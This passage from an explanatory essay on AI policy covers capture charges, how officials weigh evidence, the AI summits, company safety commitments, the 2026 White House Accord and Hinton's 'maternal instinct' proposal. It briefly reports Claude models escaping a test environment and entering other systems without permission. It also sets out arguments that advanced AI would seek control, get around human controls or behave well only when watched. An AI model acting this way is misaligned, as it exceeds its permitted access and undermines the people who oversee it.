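The timing fits the charge but does not establish anyone's motive, and Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story's power than that they planned it together. Some of his details are also weak. He notes that nobody who called for a pause on new language models in March 2023 paused their own work, but of the prominent AI executives, Elon Musk signed that call and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. He also writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the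 AI Act a few months after her speech. The European Commission did propose delaying important parts of the Act, but it did so in November 2025, and its stated reasons were competitiveness and simpler rules, not the risk of extinction.

Companies' lobbying is better evidence of their motives than the timing of their warnings. If they issued the warnings to get rules on distant harms in place of rules on present ones, they should have opposed rules on present harms and welcomed rules on distant ones. OpenAI did oppose some rules on present harms in Europe, where *Time* reported in June 2023 that it had lobbied to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. But the warnings also helped to produce SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed specifically at catastrophic harm, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

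The warnings are also older than the companies. MIRI began in 2000, 15 years before OpenAI, and many of the people who warn of extinction today have never worked for an AI developer. The companies can still profit from an argument they did not invent, but this history makes the charge of self-interest a poor guide to whether the argument is right.

Researchers from Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Pittsburgh looked for capture more systematically by reading 100 news stories published around the final negotiations on the AI Act and three global AI summits. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate influence, including lobbying, political donations and former officials taking jobs at AI companies. The companies' most common messages were that regulation stifles innovation and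 that red tape harms the national interest.

That result fits poorly with Kayser-Bril's argument, because the industry's main public message appears to be the usual complaint about regulation. But the study uses news stories, which capture what companies say in public better than what they say in meetings. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not show that attempted capture had weakened citizens' influence.

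Another theory, *information capture*, is that companies gain control by overwhelming regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in public comments, because businesses cite comparatively little in them. Companies may not need this tactic there, since they have advantages in the press, lobbying and testimony to Congress.

### The charge that a funded network sells speculation

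An article in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the opposite accusation, that activists rather than companies have captured the debate. It says a well-funded network of non-profits has turned speculation about extinction into demands for licences and limits on computing power, and cites the scenario *AI 2027* as an example of the network's marketing. It also says that safety advocates have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on campaign donations, but doesn't name a source for the figure.

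The grants to Horizon and RAND show that the funding is real, and officials should know about it. But AI progress has sped up, contrary to the article's technical argument that it was slowing as the remaining problems became harder.

The economic case in City Journal is weak too. The article quotes an estimate by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. The upper figure is 44 times the lower one, so the estimate could support almost any conclusion about whether the rules are worth having. The article also extrapolates from one federal reporting rule, with a figure of up to 1,140 hours of paperwork, to dozens of such rules applying to tens of thousands of companies. The government had proposed that rule for the few companies that develop the largest models or own very large computing clusters.

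Safety advocates can fairly reply that paying for research and advocacy is normal in a democracy, and that the Manhattan Institute also relies on donations. Both charges are flawed because a proposal's funding does not determine whether it would work. Funding is a good reason to ask for a review by someone neither side pays. It can also explain why some proposals reach Washington with a budget and a legal basis while others remain blog posts.

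### Getting an official's attention

Researchers know much less about officials' views on AI than about the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials.

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on what catches legislators' interest. In late 2021, the researchers and an AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral facts with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background about the think tank. The researchers had registered their plan in advance,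 according to the journal version, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*.

Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely than the control group to click a link or sign up for a webinar. Expert information did no better than a story. Both methods worked best on legislators in states without any AI law, who had the least experience of the subject. The experiment measured clicks and attendance, and a legislator who clicks on a story may still ask for evidence before voting.

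*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey of ordinary attendees at a public event at Harvard University. Of those with little prior knowledge, 60% gave a higher estimate of the risk afterwards and none gave a lower one. The attendees had chosen to be there and were not officials, but a newly elected legislator at a first AI briefing may be in a similar position.

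Briefings can change which bills legislators support. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes an experiment in which the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills. Those he briefed became more likely to cosponsor the bills, and so did colleagues who shared their offices. Errors in a briefing would presumably spread the same way, to legislators who never had the chance to question the speaker.

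### Weighing the evidence

Once officials pay attention, they have to decide how far a new finding should change their minds. Statisticians have a standard answer, known as Bayesian updating:

new belief = old belief + *k* × (study result − old belief)

The weight *k*, which lies between 0 and 1, equals the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Suppose an official expects a school meals programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study reports 6. If the belief and the study are equally uncertain, *k* is one half and the official should now expect 4 points. If the study's variance is three times the belief's, *k* is one quarter and the official should expect 3 points.

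Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how closely people follow this rule. They recruited 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw new results and then assigned probabilities again. The study randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the person had expected, and whether they came with narrow margins of error, wide margins or no stated margin.

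People changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news, and paid too little attention to margins of error. Together, these habits could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies, with a range of likely effects 31% too narrow. Researchers showed no less bias than policymakers. But policymakers started out expecting larger effects, and were more certain of them despite knowing less about the research, much as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict. People responded more to a study's precision when they were given its size instead of its margin of error. However, the tests of bias used hypothetical results, and the answers didn't affect anyone's budget.

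Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reported more reassuring findings from Brazil in *How Research Affects Policy*. They offered 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of trials of early childhood programmes in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, officials gave up tickets worth about $36. They valued large studies more than small ones, and their beliefs moved towards the findings, although about a quarter of them did not change their minds. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that officials gave more weight to good news than to bad, but their test was imprecise, so the two studies may not conflict.

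### What officials adopt

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether showing mayors evidence changed what their towns did. At a convention in Brasília, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes worked. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked municipal staff whether their town was using such letters. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32% among towns whose mayors had not been invited. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the average rise across all the invited towns was about 4 points.

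This is strong evidence that research can change policy when someone delivers it in person. But the letters were cheap and easy to send, and a trusted association of municipalities hosted the session. The researchers acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

American cities responded much less to evidence, even when it came from their own trials. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up with 30 cities that had run 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. The cities had helped design the trials and received the results in plain language, but they later used a tested version from only 27% of the trials.

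| Type of trial | Trials | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 33 | 10 (30%) |
| New letter or email | 52 | 6 (12%) |
| Change to an existing letter or email | 21 | 14 (67%) |

Whether a version had worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. There were too few trials to reliably detect a modest effect of evidence, and cities did adopt the most effective third of versions more often than the least effective third (38% versus 17%). But *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the same trials, reports that 118 forecasters, asked before the results were known, had expected cities to adopt 47% of the clearly successful versions.

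The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent the letter before the trial. A department with a routine for mailing parking fines only had to change the wording, while a department that had created a letter for the trial needed somebody to keep sending it. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful ideas, the employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

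Officials who deal with AI rarely have evidence of this kind. A city can send a reminder letter to a random half of its residents and see within months whether it brings in more tax. Nobody can randomly assign countries to an AI licensing regime, and a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe could seem to succeed for years whether or not it worked. The percentages from Brazil and the American cities therefore do not apply to AI. The habits that Vivalt and Coville measured may matter more in AI policy, because an official who overlooks a printed margin of error is unlikely to ask for one when a proposal comes without it.

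Inertia probably carries over better, since it depends on how offices work rather than on what they regulate. Whichever proposal had better evidence, a requirement to add AI test results to an existing procurement form should be easier to adopt than MIRI's off switch, which would need new institutions in several countries. Publicity may reduce the difference. The city employees wanted their leaders to make an idea a priority, and leaders may already treat a famous AI proposal as one before anyone has tested it.

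## What a place on a summit programme does for a proposal

Leaders can make an idea a priority by giving it a place at an international meeting, and in 2017 several hosts did this for a humanoid robot called Sophia. That October, it appeared at a United Nations (UN) meeting in New York on technology and development, where the deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, asked it questions. Two weeks later, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had granted Sophia citizenship. In November, the UN Development Programme named the robot its "innovation champion" for Asia and the Pacific.

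Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, had given Sophia an unusually expressive face, but its software was much less remarkable. Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that the robot recited prepared speeches at some events and ran a chatbot at others, and that it had nothing like human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, Facebook's best-known AI researcher, compared Sophia to a magic trick. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, objected to treating a machine as anyone's equal when its owner could switch it off.

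The UN wanted attention for its development goals and Saudi Arabia wanted investors to see a modern country. Sophia attracted television cameras for both, so neither host needed to know how the software worked.

Hardly any policy followed. Saudi Arabia did not explain what rights Sophia's citizenship carried. In February 2017, before these appearances, the European Parliament had suggested that advanced robots might one day need a legal status as "electronic persons". More than 150 experts opposed the idea in 2018 and blamed it partly on science fiction and sensational press announcements. In October 2020 the Parliament came out against legal personality for AI. If Sophia's publicity affected that debate at all, it probably helped the opponents.

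### How a summit chooses among proposals

The governments that hold AI summits are more serious about policy than Sophia's hosts were, but they also need attention and a successful event. These needs shape a summit from the day a government offers to host it.

The host first sets the theme. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first global AI summit, and his government chose to focus it on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A proposal to test such models before release then had an obvious place on the programme, while one about biased hiring software did not.

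Organisers want heads of government, chief executives and famous scientists as speakers because their presence makes the meeting important. A two-day programme leaves little time for anyone to examine a proposal closely. A proposal can gain credibility from its speaker's fame, although the organisers may have invited the speaker for reasons unrelated to it.

The date also creates pressure, because no government wants to host a summit and announce nothing. Sunak's officials had less than five months to prepare, which is less time than the cold fusion panel needed for its review. A voluntary commitment suits this timetable because it needs only a company's agreement, while a law or a proper trial would take much longer.

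Finally, officials negotiate a communiqué, the joint statement that participants sign. Any of them can refuse to sign, so the wording moves towards what the most reluctant participant will accept. For example, countries that disagree about licensing AI models can all agree that AI should be safe and trustworthy.

Technical scrutiny could happen at any of these points. A host could ask independent engineers to assess each measure before inviting its author to speak, and publish their assessment with the programme. Negotiators could include in the agreement a test that a signatory might fail, and name somebody to run it. Hosts and negotiators seldom take these steps. Before its summit, Britain published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. But the paper was mainly about the dangers, and the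 companies described the remedies themselves.

### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and Delhi

About a hundred participants met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. They included US Vice-President Kamala Harris, von der Leyen, a Chinese vice-minister, the heads of leading AI companies and Elon Musk, whom Sunak interviewed on stage afterwards. Trade unions and campaign groups complained in an open letter that the organisers had left out the people AI was already affecting.

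Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. The declaration warned that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it set no rules. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should be able to test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not yet given Britain that access. By the end of that year, though, the British and American governments had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

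Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, setting out which severe risks it would test for and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

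This was a much more specific promise than the Bletchley Declaration, and it had a deadline. But every company could set its own limits, which helps explain why competitors from so many countries could all sign. Sunak called the agreement a world first and said it would ensure transparency and accountability, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that Chinese and American companies both took part. Sunak and Freshfields were judging the commitments by who had signed them. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist leading an international scientific report for the summits, welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

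The organisers of the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. France and India co-chaired it, invited far more people than had attended the earlier summits, and gave more time to investment, jobs, energy use and public access to AI. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

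The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes the Paris summit as a welcome move away from existential risk. People who thought the Bletchley agenda urgent were dismayed. Neither side could point to a technical finding from the previous nine months that had made pre-release testing less useful. The changes of host and of American government explain the new emphasis better than any new evidence does.

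India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on economic development and access for poorer countries. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, President Emmanuel Macron and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attended. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. Its measures were voluntary. Companies also promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve their testing in more languages. Outsiders can check whether companies keep these promises, but neither promise would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

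### The United Nations in 2025 and 2026

The UN cannot limit participation as a summit host can, because all 193 member states belong to its General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed without a vote to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Security Council debated AI that September, and the UN launched the Dialogue the next day. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

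In the same week the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced, in an address to the Assembly, a campaign for international "red lines", uses or behaviours of AI that every country would prohibit. Her place on the programme gave the campaign a world audience before governments had agreed where the lines should go or how to detect violations.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, over American opposition. Its resolution had scheduled the first full Dialogue for Geneva that July, alongside AI for Good, a UN technology summit where Sophia had appeared in 2017. The resolution requires the panel to send the Dialogue a yearly report, so delegates should have a scientific document to read. However, the report must not prescribe policy. The panel can therefore tell governments how reliable current safety tests are, but may find it harder to tell them that a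 particular proposal would not work.

### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments gave outsiders something definite to check when the Paris summit opened. A tracker run by The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully met them.

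| Result at the February 2025 deadline | Companies |
|---|---|
| Fully met the commitments | 6 |
| Partly met them | 4 |
| Fell short | 6 |

The grades are one campaign group's judgement of what the promise required, but it is easier to verify which documents are missing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories.

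Not all of those ten wrote a framework because of Seoul. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit. The deadline seems to have had more effect on the others, since Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in about the last week before it. Officials also kept recruiting, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that they added more organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The total eventually reached 20.

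Publishing a framework on time does not show that it would prevent harm. The commitments did not require anyone outside a company to check whether its tests could detect the dangers it had listed, or whether its limits were low enough. Companies could also revise their frameworks later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a Future of Life Institute scorecard, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger levels.

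The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI and is likely to judge such changes harshly. A company may also have a good reason to revise a limit, such as learning that a test measured the wrong thing. But the promise to stop was the strongest part of the Seoul commitments, and the companies could change it without outside approval.

### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier set of promises more systematically. In July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments, including safety testing, better security and research on risks to society. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The paper measures how far all sixteen had publicly shown that they were keeping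 their commitments.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator, using only information the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, by agreeing to let its AI Safety Institute test their models.

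These figures measure public evidence, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. The companies had promised to publish proof only under the commitment on public reporting, and secrecy about security can be sensible. The method could also inflate scores. Half the companies made no audio or image models but received full marks for the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images. That commitment accounted for four of the 30 indicators, so it could add 13 percentage points to the score of a company that made no such models.

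Some promises were too vague to score with confidence, such as the one that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang's team gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The White House also created no way to monitor the commitments, so two years later the public knew little about what most of the companies had done.

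A high score is also weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices better. If so, those companies had partly promised the White House that they would continue what they were already doing. Wang and colleagues also did not examine whether full compliance would make AI safer, which would require evidence about the measures themselves.

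### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises on 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI.) The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Musk's company SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should establish:

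- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

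Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. In response, the Accord's signatories agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.

The published technical basis for the remedy is much thinner. The Accord, which Trump released on his social network, is two pages long, and one page holds the signatures. The other page has no room to specify which tests a company should run, what result would count as a failure or what an auditor must be allowed to see. More material may exist in private. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group ARI twenty days before the signing, asked Trump to release a separate voluntary framework that the government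 had drawn up for reviewing frontier models.

Researchers had already made the case for parts of the Accord. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, argued that AI companies should have a team that continually assesses their risk management, is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board. This proposal closely resembles the Accord's second and fourth layers, though the Accord's drafters may not have read the paper. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also favoured internal audit, provided that companies design it deliberately for frontier AI. The Accord leaves that design to the companies.

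External auditors face a harder problem because they still need an agreed standard before they can explain what a clean report means. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a 2024 statement by Britain's AI safety institute that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe, though testing has improved since then. Auditors can more easily confirm that a company followed its own procedures, which is useful but doesn't show whether those procedures are good enough.

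The administration asked for a technical assessment after the signing. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that on 15 October the president's AI task force asked his science advisers for a study of AI risks covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The task force has 120 days for its own work, until mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting.

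On 3 December the companies agreed to dates for carrying out the Accord, all before the end of that 120-day period. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. A company can meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

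The administration commissioned its study after the signing, the same order Reagan followed with missile defence. However, hiring an auditor costs far less than building a missile shield and is easier to undo.

Wang's team recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business and be publicly verifiable. The Accord does better than the 2023 commitments on dates, and it brings in an outsider, but it does less well on suiting each business and on public verification. It applies the same four layers to Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, as to companies that mainly build models. Mascellino describes reports to a board committee but mentions no duty to publish them. Without publication, a future study of the Accord would have the same trouble telling whether a company had done nothing or had just not disclosed what it did.

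The Accord's wording also allowed people with opposite aims to welcome it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants binding rules, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense but commits nobody to them, and Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

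### What the summits built

Defenders of summits can point to institutions that continued after the events. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* credits the Bletchley summit with agreements to create AI safety institutes, test models before release and set up an international panel of experts. Scholefield and colleagues count safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The panel's work became the International AI Safety Report, to which 33 countries contributed.

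This is a strong defence, because the institutes employ people who can do the checking that summit organisers usually skip. The American institute survived a change of government, with a new name and more emphasis on national security. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Companies and governments had agreed to something similar at Bletchley two and a half years earlier.

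Summits deserve only part of the credit for bodies such as Britain's AI safety institute. Britain had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce before Sunak announced the Bletchley summit, and that taskforce became the institute. The government might have built something similar without a summit. Still, a host that wants an impressive announcement has a reason to give such a body a permanent role, and other governments have a reason to match it. Even the companies' vague promises had some value, since Wang's team and The Midas Project needed a signed text against which to measure the companies' conduct.

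The expert report came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the next summit, in Paris. That was too late for it to have much influence on the leaders' communiqué, since negotiators had probably settled most of the text by then.

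## Prizes, famous scientists and open letters

Summit organisers invite famous scientists to attract attention, and a major prize can suddenly make a scientist famous. Several studies have used scientific papers, citations and careers to measure how other scientists respond to a prize, but they did not measure how officials respond.

### What happens to a field after a prize

*Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) covers 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It links each winner to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gives 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. Ten years after the prize, these topics were producing about 40% more papers than similar topics without a prize, and attracting 37% more newcomers.

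Jin and colleagues matched each prizewinning topic with five similar topics from the same discipline. As a group, the matched topics had followed the same path as the prizewinning ones for ten years before the prize on six measures, including papers, citations, newcomers and the number of star scientists. The researchers then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose both groups publish 100 papers a year when the prize is announced, and ten years later the matched topics publish 200 and the prizewinning topics 280. Because the matched topics also grew, the prize can't explain all 180 extra papers. The comparison therefore focuses on the 40% gap between 280 and 200.

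This method cannot correct for anything a prize committee knew that the six measures missed. A committee might honour a topic just after a new instrument has made it easier to study, and the topic would have grown without the prize. Jin and colleagues therefore report a statistical association and do not claim that prizes cause growth. They also counted about four topics for every award, so many of their "prizewinning" topics were probably not what the committee meant to honour. Of these topics, 40% did not outgrow their matched group.

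One of their results does concern a government body, the NIH. Among prizewinning topics with NIH grants, funding stayed level after the prize, even though scientists moved towards these topics and the topics grew.

In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang studied biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators, a prestigious position with generous funding. To separate status from quality, they compared citations to papers the scientists had published before the appointment with citations to matched papers by others. The appointment could not have improved papers that were already in print, but their citations still rose slightly for a short time. The rise was larger when the paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had been less well known.

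Other researchers may lose attention as a result. In *Status Spillovers* (2018), Brian Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart found that papers on subjects close to a new investigator's work lost citations after the announcement. Prizewinning topics can still grow, because a topic can produce more papers while readers concentrate on the winner's. If officials behave similarly, a famous scientist's proposal could draw attention away from better proposals on similar subjects, but none of these studies tested that.

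### Geoffrey Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Most of that research dates from the 1980s. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That May, he said he had no "nice, simple solution" he could push, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

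In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI. Egan reports the main steps of his argument in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*.

1. Any sufficiently intelligent AI agent will try to stay alive and gain control, because both help it achieve its other goals.
2. Keeping such an AI submissive will fail, because it will be much smarter than people and will find ways around their controls.
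3. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
4. Developers should therefore make AI care about people as a mother cares about her baby.
5. Most of these AI mothers would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

The third step is the weakest. A baby's cry affects its mother because evolution shaped her to respond. The example shows that intelligence and care for a weaker being can go together, but not how to produce that care in a machine. The fifth step is stronger than it may seem. An agent that cares about people can foresee that losing its concern would be bad for them, so it has a reason to keep caring. But Hinton said only that "most" would do so, and a single powerful exception could be enough to cause a disaster.

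Hinton also said that he did not know how to do this technically and that researchers should work on it. His proposal was therefore a goal that nobody had yet designed a method to achieve.

### What a technical version would have to specify

An engineer who wanted to build a caring AI would first have to settle several questions:

- whose welfare counts, and what the AI should do when helping one person harms another
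- what counts as harm, and whether the AI may overrule people for their own good
- how training would produce lasting concern for people rather than a convincing imitation
- what would stop later training, or the AI itself, from removing that concern
- which test result would show that the method had failed

Hinton's phrase leaves a lot open. One attempt at an answer, a preprint from Semmelweis University in Hungary titled *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), reverses the roles, so that the AI starts as a child and a "mother" network teaches it to care. The child lives in a tiny simulated world where a few people get thirsty. Each request for water has to be met within two steps, and the water may be poisoned. The child can give the water, replace it or work on its own task for a reward.

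Balogh had to define harm before any learning began. A harmless outcome scores 1, a missed request 0.2 and a poisoning 0. When an action affects several people, the lowest score counts. The child learns to score each action by both its immediate result and the harm it could still avoid afterwards. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, working on its own task does no harm yet, but leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it. That action scores 0.2 because the request will be missed, while replacing the water scores 1. A veto then blocks every action that scores below one half, if a better one exists.

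The veto matters because if the program only scaled down the reward for a harmful action, it would still take the action when the reward was large enough. Balogh also proved that if a learner's goals and inputs do not depend on what happens to other people, it learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful, so concern for others has to come from outside its own goals.

In the experiments, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. However, the guarantees require a correct model of each action's consequences, an exact description of the situation (27 roles cover the whole simulated world) and a safeguard on later learning. Nobody can yet supply the first two for ordinary life. The two conditions that matter most to Hinton's argument are that the child is more capable than its mother and that it would choose to keep the mechanism. Balogh did not test the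 first and has no general result on the second.

When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether research on his proposal had begun, he replied "Not really", as Balogh recounts. By October 2026 he was questioning whether a protective drive could last in systems that rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). The proposal also seems to have had little official response. The White House Accord of September 2026, for example, includes nothing like it.

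### Objections and defences

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, draws on his argument and adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee its behaviour once its incentives changed. A reply to Thagard, excerpted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, supports his view and describes simulated emotion as strategic.

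Thagard's point about biology rules out a literal maternal instinct, but Hinton's proposal may not need one. A machine that reliably protected people would keep them just as safe if it felt nothing. The worry that a machine would only simulate care is harder to answer, because training rewards behaviour that looks caring, and a system that behaved well only while somebody was watching could earn the same rewards.

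Others dislike the goal itself. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his framing was wrong and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, preferred cooperation between people and AI to instilling human values in AI. Boran calls the metaphor sexist because it treats self-sacrifice as natural for women, and wants governance and accountability instead. Li's objection would apply even if the technical problem were fully solved, because humans would stay in the position of babies permanently and never outgrow the need for permission, as children do.

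Defenders can point out that biology has a switch of roughly the right kind. illuminem describes how hormones make adult animals that avoid infants feel compelled to care for them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has also argued that AI researchers should study parents, grandparents and teachers, because these people already deal with the problem of passing on values. This is a good reason to fund research on care, regardless of the details of Hinton's analogy.

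Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, partly defended the metaphor, and his response shows that people can endorse a metaphor without agreeing on what it implies. He supported simple built-in guardrails and named two, empathy and "submission to humans", although Hinton had just told the conference that submission would not work.

### What the Nobel Prize added

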